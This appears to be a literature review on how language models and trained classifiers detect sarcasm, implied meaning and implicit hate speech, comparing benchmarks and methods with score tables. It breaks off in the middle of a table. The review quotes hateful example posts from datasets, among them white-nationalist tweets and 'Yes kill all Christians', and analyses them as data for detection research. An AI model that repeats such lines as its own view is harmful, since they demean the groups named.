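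In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept the words fixed and changed the situation. They took 300 everyday questions, such as "Don't you feel cold?", and used GPT-4o to write several scenes for each. The model then had to choose which of five comments the speaker was implying.

| Test | Guessing | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues, yes or no | 50% | GPT-4, 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, constructed dialogue | 50% | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 81% | 91% |
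| Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues, natural dialogue | 50% | 60% | 78% |
| Arai and Ren, 400 hard cases | 20% | o3, 67% | 88% |

The result on the natural dialogues is the most worrying, although there are only 50 of them, so a score of 60% isn't clearly better than guessing. The scores on the other items may also be too high. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues found that models often picked the right interpretation without seeing the context or the remark, presumably because it was plausible anyway. A model could likewise pick the right interpretation of implicit hate by guessing a familiar stereotype from the name of a group.

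The gap in the last row is probably exaggerated. Arai and Ren chose the hard cases partly because models and annotators disagreed about them. They had also kept only cases where at least four of five annotators agreed, which favours the human score.

Their examples of mistakes are more useful here than the averages. In one scene, a child is struggling with heavy groceries and an older sibling asks, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" Annotators took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." So a model can find an implied insult where there is none, even when nobody has asked it to look for offence.

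### Putting a theory in the prompt

Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, tried to improve such interpretations by explaining a theory of pragmatics to the model. One prompt summarised Grice's cooperative principle and maxims, another summarised relevance theory, and both told the model to reason using the theory before answering. The researchers compared these prompts with one that asked only for the answer and one that asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The test had 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, white lies and broken maxims.

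| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Grice | Relevance theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 87.7% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.6% | 69.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| phi-4 | 78.1% | 77.5% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7% | 69.6% | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 61.2% | 66.0% | 68.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 59.2% | 65.6% | 60.4% |

The prompt with a summary of Grice scored higher than both ordinary prompts with every model, by between 3.5 and 9.6 percentage points. The gains were largest on irony, where GPT-4o scored 69% with the answer-only prompt, 86% with step-by-step reasoning and 92% with the Grice summary. For phi-4, step-by-step reasoning lowered the irony score from 74% to 67%, while the Grice summary raised it to 90%.

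The researchers tested whether any impressive-sounding theory would work. GPT-4o scored 84.0% when told to reason with graph theory. They also invented a "Distance-Primacy" theory, in which a remark's meaning depends on how far apart the speakers are standing. GPT-4o scored 86.9% when the prompt explained this theory and 90.0% when the prompt only named it, almost the same as when the prompt only named Grice's theory (90.2%). The name "Grice" therefore seems to help little, and the benefit comes from explaining his theory.

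The explanation, however, includes a hint by stating that an apparent breach of a maxim means the speaker intends something other than the literal meaning. Sato and colleagues chose their five types of question because they involve non-literal meaning, so a model that simply favoured non-literal readings would do better on this test. None of the unrelated theories contained a similar hint. Adding sincere remarks to the test would show whether the prompt also makes models infer implications that aren't there, as in the scene with the groceries.

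Training can also teach this kind of reasoning to much smaller models. Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), in *Understand the Implication*, trained models with one to two billion parameters on indirect answers with written explanations. For example, an explanation might say that answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means "obviously yes". These models were 11 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the answers alone, and the best one performed about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without this training.

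### Who decides what is sarcastic?

Researchers label sarcasm datasets in three ways. The easiest is to collect tweets that their writers tagged #sarcasm or #irony. For *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) took a dataset of this kind with about 51,000 tweets and removed 7,804 of them as noisy. The second way is to have writers label their own texts. In iSarcasmEval, another of the six datasets in *SarcasmBench*, the writers also rephrased each sarcastic text to say the same thing plainly. The third way is to ask outside annotators, who see the tweet without its hashtag.

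Labels from authors, hashtags and outside annotators measure different things. Authors know what they intended, but their readers may not. People may add #sarcasm because the words alone don't make the sarcasm clear, in which case removing the tag removes the only evidence of it. Outside annotators' labels show whether a reader can recognise the sarcasm, but annotators miss remarks that depend on context they haven't seen. In one dataset, half the tweets originally had a sarcasm hashtag, but annotators labelled only 77 of the 489 tweets sarcastic in the version that Zhang and colleagues used. If that version kept the original mix, annotators rejected most of the hashtags.

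Some of the model mistakes that Zhang and colleagues report look more like doubtful labels. "i love doing laundry" is labelled sarcastic, and "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" is labelled sincere. All three models they compared called the second one sarcastic, and many people would too. Under Camp's standard of the reasonable reader, annotators' labels are the most relevant ones for implied offence.

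### Benchmarks and step-by-step reasoning

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 language models with smaller models trained on each dataset and concluded that the smaller ones detected sarcasm better. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the language models, averaged an F1 of 68.4 when given two examples, while the figures for RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, average 72.5.

That comparison is unreliable because the F1 scores aren't all of the same kind. On iSarcasmEval, GPT-4's 52.3 is for the sarcastic class alone, while RoBERTa's 63.5 appears to be an average over both classes. Averaged over both classes, GPT-4's score would be about 69.5, higher than RoBERTa's. Accuracy is easier to compare, and the table gives it for three datasets, two of them from online debates.

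| Dataset | RoBERTa, trained | GPT-4 Turbo, two examples | GPT-4 Turbo, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAC-V1 (debates) | 70.1% | 73.3% | 72.2% |
| IAC-V2 (debates) | 80.7% | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| iSarcasmEval | 78.9% | 79.3% | 65.9% |

Neither model is clearly better. On iSarcasmEval, both were less accurate than a program that labels every text sincere, which would have been right 87% of the time. GPT-4 correctly identified 34 of the 38 sarcastic texts but also labelled 58 sincere ones as sarcastic.

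Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 worse on all three, and its average F1 over the six datasets fell from 68.4 to 64.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people recognise sarcasm as a whole rather than through a chain of logical steps. On iSarcasmEval the decline came mostly from extra false alarms, so another possibility is that a model asked to explain a remark tends to see sarcasm that isn't there.

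Later researchers still disagree about whether small trained models or language models are better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Commander-GPT*, report that small trained models still do better on posts with images. *RAM-SD* (2026) describes language models as the state of the art, though sensitive to the wording of the prompt and weak on cultural nuance.

In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They took 690 lines of television dialogue, about half sarcastic, and sorted the sarcastic ones into seven types, such as deadpan, polite and self-deprecating. Models had to name the type or answer "not sarcasm". In one prompt, the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning. In another, they told the model to identify the emotions of the situation and the remark, then look for a mismatch. Macro F1 here averages over all eight categories, so rare types count as much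 as common ones.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step by step | Macro F1, direct | Macro F1, step by step | Macro F1, emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 57.1% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 47.7% | 55.1% | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 46.8% | 53.0% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 50.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 41.5% | 46.1% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

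Step-by-step reasoning raised every model's accuracy, but macro F1 rose clearly for only two of the five. Answering "not sarcasm" every time would have been right about half the time, so the accuracy gains may not contradict the SarcasmBench result. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude recognised 91% of the sincere lines but only 10% of the polite sarcasm, the type that includes "Wow, what an interesting outfit you've chosen." The emotion prompt raised recognition of polite sarcasm to 33% but lowered recognition of sincere lines to 66%. A fifth annotator, who labelled the lines independently, had a macro F1 of 0.67 against the consensus of the first four, well above the best model's score.

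The newest models in these sarcasm tests date from 2025, and later ones may do better. The low scores on polite sarcasm matter most for implied offence, because an insincere compliment contains little that a toxicity classifier can detect.

### Comparing the words with the situation

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, split the problem into parts. Their system, WM-SAR, sends separate prompts to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and combines the answers with a simple formula:

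1. One prompt rates how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1, ignoring everything else. Call this M.
2. Another imagines a likely situation for the remark: who is speaking to whom, where, and what has just happened.
3. A third rates how people would normally judge that situation, also from −1 to 1. Call this E.
4. The program calculates D = M − E and checks whether M and E have different signs, treating anything between −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral.
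5. A further prompt rates how well the remark fits a sarcastic intention, from 0 to 1. Call this T.
6. Logistic regression, with weights learned from labelled examples, turns the size of D, the sign check and T into a probability of sarcasm.

In "What a brilliant plan, it only cost us the house", the words might get M = 0.6 and losing a house might get E = −0.8. The difference of 1.4 and the opposite signs both point to sarcasm. In a real comment, someone apologised for interrupting a debate to correct a mistake. The system calculated M = 0.10, E = 0.60 and T = 0.10. It correctly classified the comment as sincere because the signs agreed and the intention score was low.

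WM-SAR averaged 75.0% accuracy across three datasets, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4.1-mini with a single prompt and 71.8% for a trained BERT. The gain over the single prompt is small, and part of it may come from fitting WM-SAR's weights and threshold to each dataset, which was not possible for the single prompt. WM-SAR also took 7.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.9 for the single prompt.

The comparison between words and situation contributed less than one would expect from the design. Performance fell most when the researchers removed T, which is close to asking the model directly whether the remark is sarcastic, and fell less when they removed D or the sign check.

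One of the system's mistakes helps explain why. It classified "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness" as sincere, with M = 0.80, E = 0.80 and T = 0.10. The system had no information about the publication, so it constructed a situation from the words alone. Words of praise suggest something worth praising, which left no difference between M and E. The same would probably happen with "Great argument!" on its own. If the second step used the real conversation instead, E could turn negative and reveal the mismatch with M, but Inoshita and Mizuno tested only texts without their conversations.

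### From sarcasm to offence

Sarcasm and offence can occur together or separately. The two sarcastic examples below come from Gao and colleagues, and the sincere ones are invented.

| | Offensive | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | "Nice driving! Did you get your license in a cereal box?" | "Oh yeah, I'm a genius — I only failed twice!" |
| Sincere | "You're a useless driver and an idiot." | "Thanks for driving us home." |

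None of these benchmarks labels the same texts for both sarcasm and offence, so their scores don't measure how much detecting one would help with detecting the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 comments are sarcastic and 15 of those are insults. A detector that is right 75% of the time on both sarcastic and sincere comments would flag 75 sarcastic comments and 225 sincere ones. About 11 of those 300 comments, or roughly one in 27, would be sarcastic insults. A flag could help moderators decide what to read first, but it would be a very poor reason to remove a comment.

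A sarcasm score could still be useful in combination with a toxicity score, but not by simple addition, because sarcasm can change the verdict in either direction. Consider remarks about a group of people:

| Literal content | Sincere | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | harmless | offensive |
| Attack | offensive | harmless |

Sarcastic praise of a group is a common form of implicit hate, as in this invented example: "What a blessing these people are. Remember to lock your doors." A detector will miss the hate if it takes the praise literally, as WM-SAR did with the "charming publication". Raising the toxicity score of sarcastic texts would correct this.

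Sarcasm is also often used to attack prejudice. In "Of course women can't do maths. My sister must have designed that bridge by accident", the speaker repeats a prejudice to mock it. A detector that takes the first sentence literally will flag this satire as bigotry, and raising the toxicity scores of sarcastic texts would make the mistake worse. The system has to let sarcasm reverse the literal judgement, as "not" does in "They are not vermin". No weighted sum of a literal toxicity score and a sarcasm score can do this for all four combinations of toxic or harmless wording and sarcastic or sincere intent.

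Reversing the literal meaning of a sarcastic sentence is only a rough rule for interpreting it. In "I'm sure the clown in charge will explain it beautifully", the speaker doesn't expect a beautiful explanation but does mean to call the person in charge a clown. A system that reversed the whole sentence would miss the insult, so it has to identify which parts the speaker means sincerely.

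## How are classifiers trained to recover what a text implies?

A toxicity classifier can learn to connect a post with its hidden meaning if the training data states that meaning explicitly. Such datasets exist for implicit hate speech, and researchers have used them to train classifiers in increasingly elaborate ways. Most of the methods raise scores only slightly on the dataset that supplied the training examples. Results on unfamiliar data vary much more, and several methods haven't been tested on it.

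### Datasets that spell out the meaning

In 2020, Maarten Sap and colleagues published Social Bias Frames, a scheme for recording what a post implies and about whom. Crowdworkers applied it to about 45,000 posts, mostly from Reddit and Twitter, to create the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC). According to *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, by Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, the workers noted whether the post was offensive or sexual, whether the writer meant to offend, which group the post targeted, whether the writer belonged to that group, and what the post implied. Researchers usually count a post as hateful if its average offensiveness score is at least 0.5, so the label covers open insults too. ElSherief and colleagues reported an expletive rate of 28.5% in the hateful part. They also found that 31% of posts were questions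 leading up to a mean joke, a format that a classifier could learn to recognise instead of the prejudice.

For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief and colleagues wanted hateful posts without obvious signs such as slurs. They collected 4.7 million tweets from the most-followed accounts of eight kinds of US hate group and kept those with words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets containing listed swearwords or slurs, which is why these words are so rare in the dataset, and tweets that an existing classifier rated offensive. Three crowdworkers labelled each remaining tweet as explicitly hateful, implicitly hateful or not hateful. All three agreed on only 45.6% of tweets, though at least two agreed on 95.3%. When trained research assistants sorted the 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets into six classes, they rejected about 750 as not hateful.

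Three of the classes were small, so the researchers enlarged them. They trained BERT on the sorted tweets, used it to find more candidates, and added posts from SBIC and another dataset. The assistants labelled these too, which brought the whole dataset to 22,584 posts. The last column shows how often the best classifier mistook tweets in each class for harmless ones.

| Class | Example | Tweets, before and after | Missed |
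|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 1,455 → 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | 1,176 → 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | The tweet about Chicago and Detroit | 1,032 → 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | "the best places to live are majority white" | 241 → 863 | 12.3% |
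| Irony | "Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 134 → 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 57 → 666 | 5.5% |

These results may make irony look easier to detect than it is. Only 134 of the 797 ironic tweets came from the original sample. BERT had already classified many of the others as ironic, and ElSherief and colleagues warn that such tweets may be easier than average to classify. The same caveat applies to the results for inferiority and threats.

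Two annotators also wrote an implied statement for each implicitly hateful tweet, using a fixed form to name a group and describe what its members do or are. GPT-2 learned to write similar statements, with uneven results. For a tweet predicting that white people would soon not be a majority anywhere, an annotator wrote "minorities want to take over the world", while GPT-2 wrote "whites have been driven out of the country". The researchers accept GPT-2's statement as a complementary description, but it leaves out the accusation against minorities.

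A language model wrote the statements in ToxiGen, a dataset that Thomas Hartvigsen and colleagues published in 2022. Each prompt listed example statements about one of 13 minority groups, some toxic and some harmless, and the model wrote more like them. People then rated a subset. Cheremetiev and colleagues use 9,900 of the rated statements and count a statement as hateful if two toxicity scores add up to more than 5.5. Researchers often also test on DynaHate, a dataset of posts that people wrote to fool a classifier.

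*Latent Hatred* thus labels text as hateful by majority vote, SBIC by an average offensiveness score and ToxiGen by a sum of ratings. When a classifier trained on one of these datasets is applied to another, the definition of "hateful" changes along with the posts.

### Pulling a post towards its implied statement

A classifier such as BERT turns each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents it, and decides from the vector whether the post is hateful. Posts with similar words tend to get similar vectors, which is a problem when the words are harmless. Kim, Park and Han (2022), in *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning*, introduced a training method called ImpCon that moves a hateful post's vector towards the vector of its implied statement:

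1. Take a small batch of posts. Pair each hateful one with its implied statement and each harmless one with a copy in which synonyms replace some of the words.
2. Turn every text into a vector of length 1 and measure the similarity s between each two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Calculate a contrastive loss, which is low when a text is closer to its partner than to everything else in the batch.
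4. Add this to the ordinary classification loss and adjust the model to reduce the total.

For a text i with partner i⁺, the contrastive loss is

loss(i) = −log [ e^(s(i, i⁺)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(i, k)/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the other texts in the batch, including the partner. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. In this invented example, τ is 0.5 and the hateful post is "What a blessing these people are. Remember to lock your doors."

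| Similarity of the post to | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Its implied statement, "These people are thieves" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A harmless post, "These people are a blessing to our choir" | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The harmless post's copy with synonyms | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| **Loss** | **1.78** | **0.37** |

Before training, the implied statement contributes e^0.4 = 1.49 to a total of 8.87, or 17%, so the loss is −log(1.49/8.87), or about 1.78. After training, its share is 69%. The classifier needs implied statements only during training, so ImpCon doesn't slow down moderation.

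On *Latent Hatred* itself, ImpCon raised BERT's F1 only from 77.7 to 78.0. When the researchers trained on *Latent Hatred* and tested on other datasets, F1 rose from 56.8 to 60.7 on SBIC and from 53.1 to 57.9 on DynaHate. Training on SBIC gave smaller gains, of about two points on *Latent Hatred* and one on DynaHate. The gains on other datasets are real but start from a very low base, since random guessing on a dataset that is half hateful would score about 50.

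One weakness is that the loss treats every other text in the batch as something to push away, even another hateful post that implies the same thing. Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, instead push each post away from a single text with the opposite label. Their method, ImpSH, measures distance as 1 minus similarity and uses the loss

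max(0, d(post, implied statement) − d(post, other text) + α)

where α is a margin. The other text must be farther away than the implied statement, but by less than α. If the implied statement is at 0.30 and α is 0.20, a harmless post at 0.40 qualifies and gives a loss of 0.10. One at 0.25 doesn't qualify because it is too close. This rule has an awkward consequence for sarcastic praise. In the example above, the post about the choir starts at a distance of 0.3 and the implied statement at 0.8, so ImpSH would ignore the harmless sentence that most resembles the insult until other training had moved it away.

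Muhamad and Sari reran the earlier methods under the same conditions. SharedCon groups posts with the same label by similarity and needs no implied statements. AugSH is ImpSH with the implied statements replaced by copies of the posts in which some words are swapped for synonyms. HateBERT is BERT trained further on Reddit comments from banned communities. The table gives macro F1 after training on *Latent Hatred*.

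| Training method | BERT, SBIC | BERT, DynaHate | HateBERT, SBIC | HateBERT, DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.9 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 54.8 |
| ImpCon | 60.8 | 57.9 | 63.9 | 59.5 |
| SharedCon | 65.2 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 57.7 |
| AugSH | 59.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| ImpSH | 61.4 | 59.2 | 65.0 | 60.8 |

ImpSH beat AugSH by 2.2 to 6.8 points, which is good evidence that the implied statements help beyond the change of loss function. But SharedCon, which uses no implied statements, did best on SBIC with BERT, so writing them out isn't the only way to get the benefit.

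Rankings among these methods are fragile. *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024) presents LAHN, which trains on examples chosen because they are hard to tell apart. The LAHN researchers also tested ImpCon with BERT, training it on *Latent Hatred* and testing it on SBIC. They obtained a score of 54.6, six points lower than ImpCon's inventors reported. This gap is larger than most new methods' gains over ImpCon.

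### Adding background

Researchers have tried to give classifiers background knowledge that a reader could look up, such as what 88 stands for. ElSherief and colleagues added facts from the databases Wikidata and ConceptNet about the people and things named in each tweet, but BERT's F1 fell slightly, from 70.4 to 69.9 with Wikidata and 69.3 with ConceptNet.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov had Gemini 2.0 Flash write background on either the names in a tweet from the *Latent Hatred* dataset or the whole tweet. They tried four ways of giving this text to a small classifier, which had a macro F1 of 0.72 without it.

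| How the background goes in | About the names | About the whole tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Append it to the tweet | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Turn tweet and background into separate vectors and join them | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Insert the background's vector while encoding the tweet | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Have Gemini rewrite the tweet to include it | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Separate vectors probably worked best because the background was more than four times as long as the average tweet and could outweigh it. The result of 0.57 occurred because a third of the tweets contained no names, so the classifier received a row of zeros as their background.

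Gemini's background improved the score by three points at best, but ConceptNet, a static database, reached 0.74 in the same experiment, only one point lower. The background also introduced errors in the test set of about 4,300 tweets, where the classifier labeled 158 hateful tweets and 187 harmless ones correctly only without it. "Yes kill all Christians" was labeled harmless once an explanation surrounded it. A warning about what joining the far-right "groypers" does to someone's life was labeled hateful because the background linked the word to hateful ideas. The prompt had asked Gemini to relate the background to hate speech, which may have encouraged such links.

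Cheremetiev and colleagues tried the same idea with background from a version of Llama 2 and a classifier based on BERTweet, a BERT-style model for tweets. Macro F1 rose from 77.1 to 77.3, and more complex ways of combining the tweet, the background and an emotion score reached at most 77.8. Scores varied by about half a point between runs, so most of the improvement could be due to chance.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, supplied knowledge about language instead of facts. They combined each post with descriptions of six ways to disguise hate, such as irony, puns and abbreviations, and fed a language model's internal signals to a simple classifier. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, F1 on *Latent Hatred* rose from 0.63 to 0.70. With Baichuan 2, the best of the 21 variants gained only three points, and many lowered the score. Because every post receives the same descriptions,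 they can at most direct the model's attention to disguises in general, and can't supply a missing fact about a particular post.

### Matching the method to the missing information

Background information that helps explain a historical allusion is useless or even harmful for a post that is already clear, so FAID, the system in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, sorts posts by what a reader would need to understand them. "Shallow" posts can be judged from their words alone. "Targeted" posts allude to particular people or events, as in "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which the researchers read as a reference to enslaved people thrown overboard. "Context-dependent" posts, such as "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that", depend on the situation for their meaning. These types roughly match the sentence, knowledge and conversation cases, except that FAID is never given a real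 conversation and has to generate one.

It works as follows:

1. BERT receives the post with definitions of the three types and fills in a blank. The word it chooses determines where the post goes.
2. For shallow posts, BERT fills in another blank to decide between hateful and harmless.
3. For targeted posts, a large language model explains the allusions without being asked whether they are hateful. A small model, trained on a few labelled examples, then labels the explained posts. Further models train on different parts of this set, and the final one trains only on posts whose labels they agree on.
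4. For context-dependent posts, a large model infers a context and judges the post with the help of written rules. In training, it tries the rules on ten labelled examples, and other prompts diagnose its reasoning, revise the rules and check that the changes aren't too specific.

The large model is GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese. The table compares FAID with GPT-4 alone and with the two strongest competing methods, DuPL and AmpleHate. DuPL has language models debate possible signs of hate, and AmpleHate is a BERT-based classifier that relates a post's target to its context. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1 for hateful posts.

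| Dataset | FAID | DuPL | AmpleHate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC (English) | 82.3 / 82.4 | 79.6 / 81.3 | 74.7 / 75.6 | 75.4 / 76.0 |
| *Latent Hatred* (English) | 69.6 / 71.5 | 66.9 / 74.0 | 66.7 / 69.7 | 64.5 / 66.1 |
| State_ToxiCN (Chinese) | 74.7 / 73.0 | 74.0 / 80.8 | 73.6 / 81.2 | 71.9 / 72.3 |
| ProsCons (Chinese) | 91.3 / 91.4 | 80.4 / 77.4 | 89.2 / 88.7 | 82.9 / 79.5 |

FAID had the highest accuracy on every dataset, but its F1 was lower than DuPL's on *Latent Hatred* and about eight points below that of both competing methods on State_ToxiCN.

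The comparison also favours FAID in two ways. First, FAID's small models train on the test posts, though without their correct labels, so the results may not hold for posts that arrive one at a time. Second, AmpleHate had only 400 to 800 training posts. When Cheremetiev and colleagues trained plain BERTweet on the full training data, it reached an F1 of 69.6 for hateful *Latent Hatred* tweets, close to FAID's 71.5. Their test was probably harder, because a high F1 is easier to reach when hateful posts are more common. Only 29% of their tweets were hateful, while FAID's accuracy and F1 together imply at least 38% in its test.

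The most informative experiment swapped the three methods around. These are the accuracies on *Latent Hatred*, with FAID's own choice in bold.

| Type of post | Light classifier | Knowledge step | Reasoning with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | **63.7%** | 52.6% | 71.0% |
| Targeted | 60.4% | **81.2%** | 72.5% |
| Context-dependent | 60.4% | 63.9% | **68.1%** |

Explaining allusions helps a great deal with targeted posts and much less with others, which supports the idea that different posts lack different information. For shallow posts, FAID's choice saves time but lowers accuracy. Reasoning with rules was more accurate on these posts in three of the four datasets. On SBIC, it gained seven points on shallow posts and lost three on targeted ones, so using it for every post would probably have slightly outperformed FAID.

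FAID was faster than DuPL. It took 1.8 seconds per SBIC post, compared with 6.4 for DuPL, and 3.6 seconds on ProsCons, compared with 5.3 for DuPL. Small classifiers took 0.03 to 0.06 seconds.

Sorting posts by hand instead of with BERT's fill-in-the-blank method improved accuracy by three points on State_ToxiCN. It changed accuracy by less than one point on the other datasets, including a slight drop on ProsCons. Sorting with an ordinary BERT classifier instead, which sorted only half of the SBIC posts correctly, cut FAID's accuracy there to 52%. This is strange because none of the three methods scored below 66% on any type of SBIC post. The knowledge step trains itself on the posts it receives, so wrongly sorted posts may have made it less accurate.

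FAID also depends heavily on its large model. With Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4, its accuracy on *Latent Hatred* was 61.9%, lower than GPT-4's without FAID. Even with GPT-4, FAID can generate the wrong context. It labelled "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" harmless, apparently because the cheerful words led it to describe a pleasant camp. WM-SAR made the same kind of mistake with the "charming publication".

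### Training on explanations

A model can also learn to explain its classifications. Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025), in *SMARTER*, used this to reduce the number of labelled posts needed for training. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on existing explanations of toxic posts, then on 256 explained posts per label. Next, they had the model explain every possible label for each post and trained it to prefer the explanation of the correct label. With three labels, each post yields two comparisons.

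| Task | Llama, own explanations | Llama, all the data, labels only | GPT-4.1, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Hatred*, three labels | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| *Latent Hatred*, six classes | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| HateXplain, three labels | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

The figures are macro F1 scores. On the first task, the method used 7% of the data and beat training on the full dataset, but part of its lead may come from using equal numbers of each label. Explicit hate is rare in *Latent Hatred*, and macro F1 gives it the same weight as the other labels, which favors a balanced training set. On the other two tasks, full training was clearly better.

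GPT-4o-mini judged more than 96% of the explanations consistent with the label the model had chosen, but the label can still be wrong. The method only works because Llama can generate an argument for any label on request, so a moderator shouldn't take a plausible explanation as evidence that a post is hateful.

### Changing the dataset

Brook and Markov, Wei and colleagues, the FAID researchers, and Nghiem and colleagues all trained and tested on the same datasets, so their results can't show whether a classifier learned to recognise implied hate or patterns specific to one dataset. The studies of contrastive methods do test this, and Cheremetiev and colleagues compare those methods with a much simpler approach. They trained embedding models, which are general-purpose models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as search, on hateful and harmless posts with an ordinary classification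 loss.

The table gives macro F1 for classifiers trained on *Latent Hatred* (the first four columns of figures) and SBIC (the last column). Besides LAHN, the table includes two other contrastive methods. *ConPrompt*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, trains on machine-written statements and pairs each with the examples in the prompt that produced it. CCL, from *Learn from Failure* (2025), pairs posts that share a label but get different labels from an ordinary classifier.

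| Classifier | *Latent Hatred* | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen | SBIC to *Latent Hatred* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 77.7 | 56.8 | 53.1 | – | 59.6 |
| LAHN (RoBERTa) | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| CCL (HateBERT) | 77.6 | 66.4 | 63.1 | – | 61.5 |
| ConPrompt | 77.8 | 67.9 | 59.3 | – | 66.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 | – |
| Stella, 1.5 billion parameters | 79.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 80.2 | 65.4 |
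| NV-Embed, 7 billion parameters | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 | 66.4 |

NV-Embed is less than a point better than LAHN on *Latent Hatred* but 13 points better on SBIC and 20 on ToxiGen. Llama 3 8B is larger but transfers poorly, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. NV-Embed's developers trained it contrastively on general text, which may have taught it more about sentences with similar meanings than a few thousand pairs of tweets could. NV-Embed scored 72.7 on SBIC and 76.6 on ToxiGen even when Cheremetiev and colleagues left it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on its vectors. They found no mention of the test datasets in the embedding models' training details, which makes it less likely that the models were trained on those datasets.

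Like older classifiers, NV-Embed scores the same insult differently depending on which group it names. It gave "White people are stupid" a 0.53 probability of being hateful and "Jews are stupid" 0.69.

The last column matters most for implied offence. When models were trained on SBIC and tested on *Latent Hatred*, which contains few swearwords, NV-Embed's advantage over ConPrompt shrank to 0.1 points. All the specialised methods still beat ordinary BERT by two to seven points. Differences in labelling may explain part of the difficulty, since a post that is offensive by SBIC's standard need not count as hateful in *Latent Hatred*.

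On this evidence, anyone with enough labelled posts should start by training an embedding model. Contrastive training is a reasonable addition, because its gains hold on other datasets and it adds no computation per post after training. Cheremetiev and colleagues didn't train their embedding models with implied statements, so we don't yet know whether combining the two methods would combine their gains. Generated background is hard to justify for text when a static database does almost as well. FAID's knowledge step is easier to justify, but only for posts that depend on an allusion, and only if a moderator can wait seconds for each verdict.

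## How well do large language models judge implied offence when asked?

Training a classifier takes many labelled posts. A moderator without that many can ask a general-purpose language model to judge posts, either with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or with a few labelled ones (few-shot). Models used this way flag harmless text because it mentions a sensitive subject or contains a swearword, and they miss hostility in polite wording.

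### The 2024 baseline

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Go To Extremes*, tested Llama 2 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on texts from *Latent Hatred*, SBIC and ToxiGen. They removed texts with swearwords and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. Every prompt included six labelled examples, and the task took one of five forms:

- a yes-or-no question
- a choice between "A: Yes" and "B: No"
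- a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral"
- a yes-or-no question followed by a request for a step-by-step explanation
- a yes-or-no question followed by a request to name the target

The table gives the results on *Latent Hatred*. Because the two classes are the same size, the share of harmless tweets flagged is r(1 − p)/p, where p is precision and r is recall.

| Prompt | Mixtral: precision | Recall | Harmless flagged | GPT-3.5: precision | Recall | Harmless flagged |
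|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 58% | 83% | 61% | 76% | 63% | 20% |
| A or B | 52% | 100% | 93% | 70% | 76% | 32% |
| Fill the blank | 50% | 100% | 99% | 74% | 69% | 25% |
| Explanation | 62% | 81% | 51% | 73% | 72% | 26% |
| Target | 61% | 81% | 53% | 75% | 66% | 22% |

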